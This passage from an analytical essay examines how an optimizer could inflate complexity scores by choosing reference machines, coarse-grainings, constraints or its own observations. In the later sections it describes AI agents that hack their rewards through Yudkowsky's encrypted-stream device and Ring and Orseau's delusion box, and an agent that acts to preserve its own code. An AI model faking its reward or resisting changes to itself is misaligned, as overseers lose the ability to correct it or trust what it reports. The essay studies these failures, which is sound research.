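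Estimates of this kind were supported by the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that even 3-SAT, a restricted version of the problem, takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The answers to the million formulas haven't changed, but there is now less reason to think they are so deep. The result concerns how running time grows as formulas get larger, so it doesn't by itself give a new figure for 1,000 variables. The answers could still be very deep, since P versus NP remains open.

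A score based on the fastest known algorithm depends on what people have discovered, so an optimizer could keep the score high by hiding a faster one.

### Three ways to rig sophistication

Sophistication is the size of the structural part of a string's shortest description. In *Two Problems for Sophistication*, Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans (2015) use the name for a family of measures with this aim, and they argue that many of them are unsound. They say in their slides, *The problem of Sophistication*, that such a measure should have no upper bound, be able to fall below Kolmogorov complexity by any amount, and not depend much on the choice of universal machine.

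Some published versions read the model straight off the shortest program. The first bits of the program select a machine Tᵢ from a standard list, the remaining bits are input for that machine, and sophistication is the length of the first part. To show what can go wrong, Bloem and colleagues define a machine that selects Tᵢ only after reading 2ⁱ zeros followed by a one. If we call it Z,

Z(0…01y) = Tᵢ(y) when there are 2ⁱ zeros, and Z never halts otherwise.

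The list includes an efficient universal machine, which a program can select with a fixed prefix of zeros. Kolmogorov complexity on Z therefore differs from its usual value by at most a constant. If sophistication counts that machine as the model, every string that uses it gets the same score. If the definition forbids universal machines as models, the program has to select a more specific model directly. Selecting even a fairly simple model, one that would normally take 400 bits to describe, would require more zeros than the observable universe could store.

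The usual fix is to measure a model by its own Kolmogorov complexity, as the earlier definition does. Changing the machine then changes the size of every model by at most a constant. But a model still qualifies only if the description of the data that uses it is within the resolution c of the shortest description.

For example, let c be 10, and suppose a string has two good descriptions. One uses a model of 100 bits and has a total length of 1,000,008 bits. The other uses a model of 600,000 bits and has a total length of 1,000,000 bits, the shortest possible. Both qualify, so the sophistication is 100. On a machine where the small model takes five more bits and nothing else changes, the first description is 13 bits longer than the shortest and no longer qualifies, so the sophistication jumps to 600,000. With longer strings, the same five bits could cause a jump of any size.

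In their comparison of depth and sophistication, Antunes and colleagues prove that a slight change in c can have a similar effect even when the machine is fixed. For any large c, they find infinitely many strings whose sophistication falls by at least three-quarters of the string's length when c increases by a fixed multiple of log c.

Bloem and colleagues also describe reference machines that keep sophistication low for all ordinary strings. A universal machine can serve as a model of any string, since it can print the string from its shortest program, and some reference machines give this model a description short enough to qualify every time. Most definitions block this by allowing only models that halt on every input. Bloem and colleagues get around the rule by stopping the universal machine after a number of steps given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that the limit affects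 only the most exotic strings. The stopped machine halts on every input and has a fixed size. On some reference machines it is always the chosen model for ordinary strings, so their sophistication never exceeds a constant. A string could exceed that constant only if it had structure that would probably take longer than the lifetime of the universe to unpack.

Other machines raise the score by adding a penalty to every model except those that contain only the string itself. If the penalty is large enough compared with c, no other model qualifies, and sophistication equals Kolmogorov complexity up to a constant. A million coin tosses then score about a million, although sophistication was meant to give random strings a low score. An optimizer that could choose the machine could therefore get a high score for noise, even if c were fixed in advance, because it could choose a machine with a larger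 penalty.

Bloem and colleagues tentatively conclude that it may be impossible to measure sophistication objectively. They say that their arguments for this general conclusion are informal and that they would be happy to be proved wrong.

### Using the whole curve

Bédard reports that different ways of choosing a model agree, which is more encouraging, but they agree only to within logarithmic precision. For a million-bit string, that means some multiple of 20 bits. In the example above, five bits were enough to change the score from 100 to 600,000, so this agreement doesn't determine the sophistication at a single value of c.

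It helps more if we treat sophistication as a curve, with a value for each c. For two machines fixed in advance, the curves lie within a constant distance of each other if we allow shifts sideways as well as up and down. Large jumps occur where a curve is steep. Averaging the curve over a range of c about as long as the string smooths them out, and the average should change by only a few times the constant that connects the two machines. But an optimizer that can design the machine can still make that constant arbitrarily large.

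Antunes and colleagues repair depth in a similar way, by replacing a running time with the length of the shortest halting program that runs at least that long. Switching between universal machines in a broad class then shifts the depth curve by at most a constant, so fixing an idling machine in advance no longer multiplies every score. The rescaled depth curve also matches the sophistication curve, up to shifts on the order of the logarithm of the string's length.

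But this scale hardly distinguishes between feasible computations. A program of a few hundred bits can count to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so even a calculation with that many steps would score only a few hundred bits. A designer who wants to reward structure that people could produce or recognize would need a measure with a more realistic limit on computation.

### Epiplexity and the choice of observer

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose such a measure in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. They propose it for choosing machine-learning training data, not as something to maximize for its own sake.

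The definition starts with a fixed universal machine and a time limit T. The data form a random variable X, meaning a set of possible strings with a probability for each. A model P is a program that can sample strings and calculate the probability of any given string, in both cases within T steps. The best model P* minimizes

length(P) + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The second term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data once the model is known. Epiplexity is the length of P*. The time-bounded entropy is the second term evaluated at P*, the part that looks random to this observer.

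The time limit determines what counts as random. A secure pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses. An observer with unlimited time could describe that string by giving the generator and the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to polynomial time, the string has nearly maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity.

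A larger time budget can also reduce epiplexity. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules applied to a grid of cells produce recurring shapes that move and interact. An observer with unlimited time can simulate the rules exactly and needs only a short program. An observer with less time does better by learning about the shapes, which takes a longer program. So an optimizer that controlled the time budget T could search for the value that gives the same data the highest score.

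The time limit helps against one of the tricks that Bloem and colleagues describe. A universal machine is a poor model here, because calculating the probability it gives to a string would generally mean searching through an enormous number of programs. The other trick still works in some cases. Suppose that X always equals one particular string of a million coin tosses. A model that treats every string as equally likely is a very short program, but it leaves a million bits to specify. A model that quotes the string is about a million bits long and leaves nothing to specify. The two totals are almost equal, so small overheads that depend on the machine determine which is smaller, and the epiplexity is either close to zero or about a million.

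If X is drawn uniformly at random from all million-bit strings, quoting one of them doesn't help, and the epiplexity stays low on any ordinary machine. So the score also depends on whether someone describes the data as a fixed string or as one draw from a distribution.

Naming the observer makes the free parameter explicit, so designers can fix it, but they still have to choose an observer. For selecting training data, a sensible choice is the model that will be trained on it. It's harder to say which observer to use when measuring how much structure a forest or a symphony has.

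Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity with neural networks, because searching through all programs is infeasible. One estimate is the area under a network's training loss curve and above its final loss, where loss measures how badly the network predicts the data. Another adds up the differences between a student network's predictions and those of the teacher network that generates its training data. The first estimate is usually larger, but the two are correlated.

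Poor training can also inflate the first method's estimate. If the learning rate is too low, the loss falls more slowly, and the area can grow even though the data are the same. Finzi and colleagues guard against this by looking for the training settings that give the shortest total description for each compute budget. An optimizer that controlled those settings and was rewarded for high epiplexity could raise its score by leaving them badly tuned.

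## What can an optimizer gain by choosing the coarse-graining or the ensemble?

Negentropy depends on which states count as the same, so an optimizer can take the score from zero to its maximum by regrouping states, without changing anything in the world. It can't raise the score by redesigning a reference machine, because negentropy doesn't involve programs.

### Twenty coins

Suppose twenty coins lie in a row and ten of them show heads. Each coin can show heads or tails, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible rows. If we define a row's entropy as we did for the dice, and take the maximum entropy to be log₂ of the number of all possible rows, which is 20 bits, then

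negentropy = 20 − log₂(number of rows in the class)

| Grouping | Rows in the same class as ours | Entropy | Negentropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All rows in one class | 1,048,576 | 20 bits | 0 bits |
| By number of heads | 184,756 | about 17.5 bits | about 2.5 bits |
| Every row in its own class | 1 | 0 bits | 20 bits |

The coins are the same in all three cases. *The importance of the observer in science* (Standish, 2018) proposes the same calculation as a general definition of complexity. It takes the logarithm of the number of possible descriptions and subtracts the logarithm of the number that an observer treats as equivalent. Standish expects a natural choice of observer wherever the definition applies, but calls complexity meaningless if observers can't agree on the categories.

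An optimizer that can choose the grouping would put every row in its own class. If a designer prevents this by allowing only two classes, the optimizer can still score 20 bits by putting the current row in one class and the remaining 1,048,575 rows in the other. This works for any row, including one produced by tossing the coins.

The designer could instead subtract the number of bits needed to describe the class that contains the current row. Describing that class, and then the row's position within it, is one way to describe the row, so the two parts together can't be much shorter than the row's Kolmogorov complexity. For a long row of n coins, the score after the subtraction is therefore at most about n minus the Kolmogorov complexity. The choice of grouping no longer matters much, but the score now depends on a reference machine. Subtracting the bits needed to describe the whole grouping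 wouldn't help, because "every row in its own class" is a very short description.

The optimizer can also raise the maximum entropy. Suppose it counts four states as possible at each position in the row: a coin showing heads, a coin showing tails, a coin standing on its edge, or no coin. There are now 4²⁰ = 2⁴⁰ possible rows, so the maximum is 40 bits. There are still 184,756 rows with ten heads and ten tails, so when we group rows by these counts, the negentropy rises from 2.5 bits to 22.5, even though no coin is on its edge or missing. The optimizer can keep adding possibilities that never occur, so the score has no upper limit.

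If we define the maximum as the entropy of the largest class, as in the earlier dice example, all three groupings in the table give our row a negentropy of zero, because no class is larger than the one it is in. The two-class grouping still gives almost exactly 20 bits.

Choosing an ensemble causes similar problems. The Gibbs entropy of a probability distribution is the average of log₂(1/probability). It is 20 bits if all rows are equally likely, about 17.5 bits if all rows with ten heads are equally likely and no others are possible, and zero if the row is certain. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues, 2019) points out that a physical system has a definite state but doesn't "have" a distribution. The distribution could stand for an observer's beliefs, for example, or for how often a method of preparation produces each state.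 If it stands for beliefs, an observer who knows nothing about the coins can raise the negentropy from 0 to 20 bits by looking at them.

Goldstein and colleagues also note that the Gibbs entropy of an isolated classical system never changes if the distribution evolves according to the laws of motion. An optimizer inside such a system could change its score only by replacing the distribution, not by rearranging things.

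### Jaynes and the two kinds of argon

The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that thermodynamic entropy, which engineers use to calculate how much work an engine can do, depends on the experimenter's choice of variables, and that this is why it is useful. An experimenter describes a gas by a few variables, such as pressure, volume and temperature, and seldom uses more than four. According to *The Gibbs Paradox* (Jaynes, 1992), entropy measures the size of the class of microstates, or exact positions and velocities of all the atoms, that fit the values of those variables. Two experimenters who use different variables can therefore correctly assign different entropies to the same gas in the same microstate.

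Jaynes illustrates this with an imaginary discovery. Suppose there are two kinds of argon, A1 and A2, which behave identically except that A2 dissolves in "Whifnium", an element nobody has found yet. A partition in a container separates half a mole of A1 from half a mole of A2. When somebody removes the partition, the gases mix. Today's physicists would say that the entropy hasn't changed, which would agree with every measurement they could make. After the discovery of Whifnium, physicists would say that the same mixing raises the entropy by R ln 2, or about 5.8 joules per kelvin, where R is the gas constant.

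A2 can pass through a piston made of Whifnium but A1 can't, so A1 pushes the piston as it expands. At 300 kelvin this yields about 860 joules of work. A second piston, made of an element that lets only A1 through, yields the same amount. The total of about 1,730 joules equals the temperature times the new entropy change. Jaynes compares this to fishing, where the number of fish you can catch is an objective fact but depends on what you know about fish.

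Other physicists have reached similar conclusions about the mixing of gases. Tseng and Caticha (2001), in *Yet another resolution of the Gibbs paradox*, write that a system has many entropies and that the relevant one depends on the resolution of the experiment. *Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle* (2026) also adopts Jaynes's view that entropy measures ignorance of the microscopic state rather than disorder.

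If negentropy is defined by the variables people can currently control, an optimizer can raise it by inventing instruments. Building the first Whifnium piston would raise the negentropy of every separated pair of A1 and A2 bottles in the world. The invention is useful because it lets people extract work that they couldn't before, but it doesn't make the gas in the bottles any more orderly.

Fixing the variables prevents this. Jaynes also insists on it because the law that entropy doesn't decrease holds only if we stick to the variables we started with. Somebody who controls an extra variable can make the law appear to fail. In the argon example, an observer who doesn't know about the two kinds of argon sees the same gas before and after the pistons move. But heat has flowed out of the surroundings and turned entirely into work, so the entropy this observer records has fallen by 5.8 joules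 per kelvin. The process has used up the separation between A1 and A2, which the observer doesn't record. An optimizer scored by such an observer could keep raising its negentropy for as long as it had separated argon to mix. Jaynes adds that every physical system has more variables than anyone controls or observes, so someone who controls yet another variable can fool even an observer who knows about both kinds of argon.

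### Does physics single out a coarse-graining?

Many physicists think Jaynes gives the observer too large a role. Shalizi and Moore object in *What Is a Macrostate?* that if entropy were only ignorance, an ice cube would melt when somebody became sufficiently ignorant of it. *Entropy and knowledge* argues that the entropy of a system in equilibrium follows from a few state variables, whatever anyone knows, and that knowledge matters only for judging whether the system is close enough to equilibrium for this description to apply.

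These critics can point to several features that make some variables better than others. Energy and particle number don't change in an isolated system. Temperature differences across a room fade slowly, while collisions change a molecule's velocity billions of times a second. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, add that particles interact with others nearby, which is a reason to average over neighboring positions but not over neighboring momenta. Such considerations rule out a grouping that singles out one arrangement of molecules only because it is the current one.

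Shalizi and Moore turn this idea into a precise test. For a good set of macrostates, once we know the current macrostate, knowing earlier ones shouldn't improve our forecast of future ones. The position of a pendulum fails this test, because earlier positions show which way it is swinging. Adding its velocity fixes this. Shalizi and Moore start with whatever an observer can measure and refine the grouping until it passes. They show that there is a unique coarsest grouping that passes.

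The result is unique only for a given set of starting measurements. Suppose that every second somebody picks one of the twenty coins at random and turns it over. If h coins show heads, the number of heads falls with probability h/20 and otherwise rises, whatever happened before. Grouping by number of heads therefore passes the test. The other two groupings in the table, which have negentropies of 0 and 20 bits, also pass.

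The two-class grouping fails the test because the chance of returning to the singled-out row depends on how many coins differ from it, which the grouping doesn't record. But the optimizer can group the rows by that number instead. If a row differs from the singled-out row in d coins, d falls with probability d/20 and otherwise rises, just as the number of heads does. This grouping passes the test, and the singled-out row has a negentropy of 20 bits because it is the only row with d = 0. So an optimizer that chooses what to measure can pass the test and still get the maximum score. Shalizi and Moore accept that the starting measurements depend on the observer. They also note that physicists have several well-tested levels of description for the same fluid, some much finer than others.

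Goldstein and colleagues argue that the choice of coarse-graining matters less for large systems. In a gas with very many particles, one macrostate usually takes up more than 99.99% of the available states, and reasonable ways of drawing the boundaries between macrostates give nearly the same entropy. This limits an optimizer's gain as a fraction of the total entropy, but even a tiny fraction can be many bits. A one-kilogram book has a thermodynamic entropy of roughly 10²⁶ bits at room temperature, while a million letters of text take at most a few million bits. The entropies from two coarse-grainings could agree to fifteen significant figures and still differ by far more than the information in the text.

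A designer could instead count only negentropy that existing devices can turn into work. This blocks the tricks with coins, since declaring a new grouping doesn't create a device that can exploit it. It doesn't block the gain from inventing a Whifnium piston. It also rewards something that few people who want more complexity have in mind, because a book would score for its value as fuel, whatever was printed in it. (All these tests take the laws of physics as known, and an agent that revised its physics would have to decide how the old grouping carried over.)

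### Effective complexity and McAllister's objection

The physicists Gell-Mann and Lloyd proposed a measure in which the ensemble depends partly on the object. They define an object's effective complexity as the length of a highly compressed description of its regularities. To separate the regularities from the random features, they look for an ensemble in which the object would be a typical member. The description of the ensemble covers the regularities, and whatever distinguishes the object from other members counts as random.

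An object is typical of many ensembles, so the definition needs a rule for choosing one. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, give an exact version. For a string x and an ensemble E with entropy H(E),

effective complexity of x = min { K(E) : x is typical of E and K(E) + H(E) ≤ K(x) + Δ }

"Typical" means that E gives x a probability not much below 2^(−H(E)), and Δ is a small allowance. An ensemble that meets both conditions counts as a good theory of x, and the definition uses the simplest such ensemble. The measure is closely related to sophistication but uses probability distributions instead of sets.

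Like sophistication, effective complexity is low for noise. Ay and colleagues prove that if Δ is large enough, the effective complexity of a random string is at most about the logarithm of the string's length, or around 20 bits for a million coin tosses.

They also allow a scientist to add constraints. Suppose a scientist studying the state of the universe considers it important that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, is about 1/137. This scientist will accept only ensembles whose average value for the constant is close to that. Adding a constraint never lowers the effective complexity and often raises it, so the same universe tends to be more complex for this scientist than for one who treats the constant as an accident.

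An optimizer could use constraints to give noise a high score. Suppose it treats every one of the million tosses as important and requires the ensemble's average for each toss to equal the actual result. The only ensemble that satisfies this is the one in which the actual string is certain. Describing that ensemble takes about a million bits, so the effective complexity rises from about 20 bits to about a million. If the constraints exclude every good theory, the definition assigns a value of infinity, so an optimizer could get the highest possible score by choosing constraints that no ensemble can satisfy.

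Ay and colleagues show that the gain is limited when a random string satisfies the constraints and Δ is again large enough. Constraints from a broad class can then add no more than about the length of their own description. The extra million bits in the example come from the list of constraints, so a designer could limit the effect by allowing only constraints with short descriptions.

The philosopher James McAllister argues that the problem is more basic, because an object has no single set of regularities. In a long record of air temperatures, one investigator might treat the yearly cycle as the regularity and everything else as noise. Another might include the daily cycle, and a third might include the effects of passing weather systems. Each choice gives the record a different effective complexity, and the best choice depends on what the investigator wants to know. For a string with no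 physical interpretation, McAllister argues, the effective complexity is close to zero, equal to the Kolmogorov complexity, or arbitrary, depending on the extra rule used to pick out the regularities.

Ay and colleagues choose the simplest good theory, which gives one value once the machine, the allowances and the constraints are fixed. McAllister would count this choice as one more extra rule. Céspedes and Fuentes (2019), in *Effective complexity*, accept that the set of relevant regularities isn't unique, but reply that properly defining the context of investigation could in principle give unique values. They add that the measure is then informative about the context as well as the object. This answer is reasonable for scientists, who can report the context along with the number. It is less reassuring when the number is a reward, because an optimizer can change the context instead of the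 object.

Leaving out the constraints doesn't solve the problem either. Aaronson and colleagues point out that a string produced by a short program with access to random numbers almost certainly has low sophistication, because the set of about equally likely outputs is a simple model of it. If simple laws and chance produced the things around us, nearly all of them would have low unconstrained scores. Ordinary complex things get high scores only if someone decides which features count or limits the computing power available for describing them.

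### The coffee automaton

Aaronson and colleagues faced this decision when they tried to measure the apparent rise and fall of complexity as cream mixes into coffee. The cup starts out simple, with one layer on top of the other, then develops complicated tendrils, and becomes simple again as the liquids mix completely. Entropy can't describe this rise and fall because it keeps increasing throughout.

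The simulated cup is a square grid that starts with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. In the interacting version, each cell holds one particle, and at each step the program swaps one cream particle with a neighboring coffee particle. In the non-interacting version, every cream particle moves one cell in a random direction at each step, and any number can share a cell.

The program replaced each cell with the average of a small square of cells around it. It then sorted the averages into three levels (mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream) and compressed the resulting image with gzip, a standard file-compression program. The size of the compressed file was the complexity score. The compressed size of the original grid estimated entropy.

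In both versions, the entropy estimate rose while the complexity score rose and then fell. The peak score grew roughly in proportion to the width of the grid, and the time to reach it grew with the number of cells. Other compression programs gave similar curves.

However, part of this complexity came from the three levels. Suppose the smoothed image shades gradually from cream at the top to coffee at the bottom. Some row must lie on the border between two levels, where tiny random differences push its cells to one side or the other. The row then looks like a string of coin tosses, which gzip can't compress.

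To remove this artefact, Aaronson and colleagues used seven levels instead of three. They also changed any cell that was one level away from the most common level in its row to match that level. The interacting version still showed a similar rise and fall, with somewhat more noise. The non-interacting version's curve became flatter and much lower, so they concluded that most of its earlier rise was an artefact.

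They also prove that the non-interacting version never becomes complex if the grid and the smoothing squares are large enough. Each cream particle moves independently, so the average amount of cream in a large square stays very close to its expected value, which depends only on the square's row. Anyone who knows the width of the grid and the number of steps can therefore calculate the whole smoothed image. For a grid 100 cells wide after 10,000 steps, those two numbers take about 20 bits to write down. But with ten shades of gray, the proof would need squares more than 50 cells wide on that grid, so the result mainly applies to much larger grids. For the interacting version, they have only simulations, and they note that compressed file sizes can't prove that something is complex.

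Aaronson and colleagues gained nothing from a high score and removed the artefact when they found it. An optimizer rewarded by the original score would have a reason to produce more of the artefact. If it could choose the levels, it could use only two and put the border at exactly half cream. The averages in a fully mixed cup would then be close to the border everywhere, so the smoothed image would be full of random blotches and get a high score. If it could choose the size of the smoothing square, it could shrink the square to a single cell, and the smoothing would no longer remove any noise.

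An optimizer could bring much of the artefact back into the repaired score by turning the cup on its side. The score compares cells along horizontal rows because the cream starts out in a horizontal layer. If the layers ran vertically, each row would contain a range of levels, and the correction would miss most of the random differences along the borders.

Another measure, light-cone complexity, avoids smoothing. It is the amount of information each point's past gives about its future, counting only events close enough to affect the point or be affected by it. But Aaronson and colleagues note that it stays high in a fully mixed cup where only one particle moves at each step, because the past and the future contain almost the same random pattern. An optimizer rewarded for light-cone complexity could score well by filling the cup with noise and keeping it nearly still.

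## What happens when the optimizer controls its own sensors and data?

When an agent computes its score from its own observations, the data are a free parameter that it sets by choosing what to observe. It doesn't need to redesign a reference machine or regroup states to raise its score. If it can find or build a source of high-scoring observations, its score will keep rising for as long as it observes that source.

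### Compression progress

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on scores of this kind since 1990. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposes rewarding an agent for getting better at compressing what it has seen. The agent stores everything it observes and does. A compressor, such as a neural network that predicts the next observation, looks for regularities in this history, and a separate controller chooses the agent's actions. At each step the controller receives

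reward = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

Here h is the history, including the newest observation, and p_old and p_new are the compressor before and after it learns from that observation. C(p, h) is the number of bits needed to encode h with compressor p, including the bits that describe p itself. Both terms use the same history, so the reward is the number of bits that learning saves.

Under this rule, an agent should find pure noise as unrewarding as darkness. Observations in a dark room compress almost completely, so there is soon nothing left to learn, while observations of white noise never compress. Schmidhuber adopted the rule in 1991 because his 1990 version rewarded prediction errors, which are always high for noise.

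He argues that the same drive explains much of science and art. Newton's law of gravity is a short piece of code that compresses many observations of falling objects. A listener who wants a new song will choose one with an unfamiliar pattern that is quick to learn, rather than one heard ten times in a row or one too strange to follow. Comedians combine familiar ideas so that the whole has a shorter description than the parts. He also recalls grinning in the mirror whenever he got better at juggling. Most of this evidence is informal, although he notes that a related measure, the change in an observer's beliefs, has predicted some patterns of human visual attention.

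Schmidhuber accepts that the score depends on the observer, and he says that any objective theory of good art must take the observer as a parameter. Twelve-tone music, for example, is more interesting to someone who has studied its rules. A designer has to supply the compressor, its learning algorithm and the measure C.

The data matter just as much, as we can see by adding up the rewards over the agent's life. Each observation costs some bits when it arrives, and later learning reduces the cost. Apart from a constant for the initial compressor,

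total reward = bits the observations cost on arrival − bits the whole history costs at the end

An agent with a good compressor can always store an observation uncompressed, so the first term can't be much larger than the number of bits received. The highest total therefore comes from data that look completely random at first and later turn out to be simple. Ordinary scenery scores low because an experienced agent can already predict most of it.

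### The encrypted stream

Schmidhuber presented his theory in October 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The New Atlantis (2009), which covered the talk live, reports that he used the dark room as an example and said that the change in the number of bits needed is what matters. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who researches how to make AI systems pursue their designers' intended goals, objected during the questions. By Yudkowsky's account in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a talk he gave in 2016, Schmidhuber had proposed compression progress as the only goal an advanced AI needs. Yudkowsky replied that the best way to maximize it is to build a device that encrypts streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key.

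Suppose the device encrypts a million zeros with a random 256-bit key and shows the result to the agent. Without the key, a good cipher's output looks random, so the agent needs about a million bits to store it. Then the device reveals the key. The agent can now replace the stored stream with the key and an instruction to encrypt a million zeros, which together take about 300 bits. The first time, it also needs a few thousand bits for the cipher program. After that, the reward is about 999,700 bits per cycle. The device then picks a new key and starts again.

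The agent can't get ahead of the device by guessing keys. *The whole universe cant search 500 bits* (Omohundro, 2014) cites a calculation that a one-kilogram computer at the limits of physics could perform at most 10⁵¹ operations per second. At one key per operation, trying all 2²⁵⁶ keys would take that computer about 4 × 10¹⁸ years.

The formula for total reward supports Yudkowsky's claim that this is the maximum, or very nearly. The device yields more than 0.999 bits of reward for every bit the agent receives, and the ratio gets closer to 1 as the streams get longer. Schmidhuber estimates that a human brain could store about 10⁵ bits of sensory input per second for a lifetime of 3 × 10⁹ seconds. An observer with those limits could watch one encrypted stream every ten seconds and collect nearly 3 × 10¹⁴ bits of reward over a lifetime, and no career in science or music could yield noticeably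 more.

Meanwhile, nothing becomes more complex. Each stream had a description of about 300 bits from the start, and only the agent's ability to find that description changed. The device has to choose the keys itself, using a random source the agent can't see, because a key chosen by the agent would already be in its history and would not surprise it.

Boredom doesn't solve the problem either. According to Schmidhuber, the agent loses interest in data that it can't compress now and, judging by experience, probably won't be able to compress later. But after a few rounds, experience suggests that the device's streams always become compressible, so this rule doesn't make the agent lose interest in them.

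The 2008 paper treats curiosity as an aid to other goals. It says that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems given to them, and it sets aside the possibility that curiosity could be harmful. The agent's full reward combines external and curiosity rewards, for example by adding them. But if an agent earns 1 point for finishing a task and 999,700 curiosity points for each key, adding them makes the task irrelevant. A designer would have to choose how to weight the two rewards, or cap the curiosity reward.

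### Looks's caveats and Schmidhuber's position

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) discusses a similar objection, credited to Steve Rayhawk. A pseudorandom generator expands a random seed of n bits into a sequence of 2ⁿ bits. A computationally limited agent stores the whole sequence, then learns the seed and compresses the sequence to about n bits. Increasing n can make the compression progress arbitrarily large, but most people would find it very uninteresting.

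Looks shows that the problem depends on how the agent counts computing time. If the agent ignores computing time and the compressor may use any of a very broad class of programs, the problem disappears. The agent can store a short prefix of the sequence and a program that tries every seed until one reproduces the prefix. That description is about as short as one containing the seed, so learning the seed saves almost nothing.

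Schmidhuber also proposes a measure that adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so halving the time lowers the measure by one bit. With this measure, Looks finds that learning the seed gains at most about log n bits. The gain is so small partly because his sequence is exponentially long, and even printing it takes 2ⁿ steps. For the encrypted million zeros, the search takes about 2²⁵⁶ steps and encrypting with the known key takes a few million, so learning the key would gain roughly 240 bits. That is far less than 999,700, but the device could still produce this gain repeatedly.

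These figures assume that the agent has already found the search program and can give it credit without running it to the end. Looks notes that the principle is meant for real agents, which can't do this. He therefore suggests weighting the data so that the agent is rewarded for compressing books or pictures of faces but not for compressing pseudorandom sequences. He calls this somewhat less elegant but perhaps more practical. The designer then has to decide in advance which data are worth understanding.

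Looks's other caveat concerns people's impatience. In standard theory, a reward r that arrives after a delay t is worth rγᵗ now, where γ is a constant below 1. Experiments suggest that people and many animals value it closer to r/(1 + t), which makes their preferences change as rewards approach. For example, someone who follows this rule prefers 8 units in eleven days to 5 units in ten days, but ten days later would rather have the 5 units immediately. Such a person would use up the pleasures of a painting too quickly. Looks suggests that people prefer art that limits how fast they can consume it, even when something else offers more total progress. Yudkowsky's device could easily ration its keys, so this preference wouldn't rule it out.

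Looks thanks Schmidhuber for discussing these ideas, but neither Looks nor Yudkowsky reports a response from him. The closest thing to one is a remark in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) that a limited predictor will find some patterns hard to detect, which will discourage the agent from spending much effort on creating them. In the paper's main example, the agent learns to open red boxes, which contain easily learned patterns, rather than blue boxes, which contain white noise. An encrypted stream is like a blue box that turns red when the key arrives. The remark applies to streams whose keys never arrive, but not to the device, which depends on the key arriving.

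An agent that controlled its own memory wouldn't need a device. Suppose it discovers a 1,000-bit law that compresses a million bits of data to almost nothing, then erases both the data and the law. The reward formula compares the old and new compressors only on the history that remains, so the erasure doesn't reduce the agent's reward. When the agent sees similar data again, it can rediscover the law and collect nearly a million bits of reward a second time. Schmidhuber's instruction to store everything rules this out, although his stated reason is that the data are the only basis for knowledge of the world. If the agent erases only the law, the formula subtracts the bits it has lost, so the agent gains nothing by forgetting. It would gain under a variant that counted gains and ignored losses.

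### The delusion box

The encryption device is part of the external world, and the agent observes it accurately. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, instead consider an agent that can alter its observations directly. They place a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world, which they call the inner environment. At every step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the inner environment and a program to the box. The box runs the program on the inner environment's output, and the agent sees only the result. At first, the program leaves that output unchanged.

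They ask which of four idealized agents, all variants of Hutter's AIXI, would use the box.

The *reinforcement-learning agent* receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. It sets the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Ring and Orseau calculate that it does this, at the latest, once it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − r) to the box existing, where r is the average reward it expects without the box. If r is 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds.

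The *goal-seeking agent* gets credit once, when its observations indicate that it has reached a goal, and the credit halves with each step of delay. It uses the box if faking the observations is quicker than achieving the goal. If faking takes 3 steps and achieving the goal takes 10, a probability of 1/128 that the box exists is enough.

The *prediction-seeking agent* gets credit for each observation it predicts correctly. Once it believes the box exists, it has the box show it a predictable sequence, since real observations might surprise it.

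The *knowledge-seeking agent* tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can by some distant time. Suppose eight environments remain, all equally likely and all containing a box. Well-chosen observations of the inner environment might cut them to four, then two, then one. If the agent tells the box what to show, all eight environments predict the same observation, so the agent can't rule any out. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent won't use the box consistently. Their argument is for a version that already knows the true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

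A complexity maximizer scored on its observations can resemble any of these agents, depending on the measure:

| Score | Observations that raise it | Would the agent use the box? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negentropy | a blank screen | yes, like the prediction-seeking agent |
| Logical depth | the output of a long computation | yes, like the reinforcement-learning agent |
| Kolmogorov complexity | random noise | seldom, like the knowledge-seeking agent |
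| Compression progress | encrypted data followed by the key | yes, if the box can hide a random key |

Logical depth is a less clear case than negentropy. The box in the model runs any program in a single step, so producing depth takes no extra time. A real box would need as much computing time as the slow growth law requires, and its output really would be deep. But the agent could do this computing behind its own screen and ignore the forests and libraries that the score was supposed to make it value.

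The knowledge-seeking agent seems to be the best model for a designer to copy, because it is interested in the outside world and would have no use for a delusion box, but its score also rewards noise. Every environment it considers is a deterministic program, so it treats a random bit as evidence about which program is running. Each random bit rules out about half of the remaining possibilities, as a well-designed experiment would, so the agent could watch static forever. Ring and Orseau say that with AIXI's usual weights, this agent tries to maximize the Kolmogorov complexity of what it knows about its environment.

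An agent that fakes its own reward may still act on the world. In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code. They show that, in a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to keep its code intact. The delusion box already gives it the highest possible reward, so the only remaining danger is an interruption. It can fake the reward without changing its other observations, so it can still watch for threats. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents generally have to replace their observations to raise their scores, and they lose some information by doing so.

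### Noisy televisions

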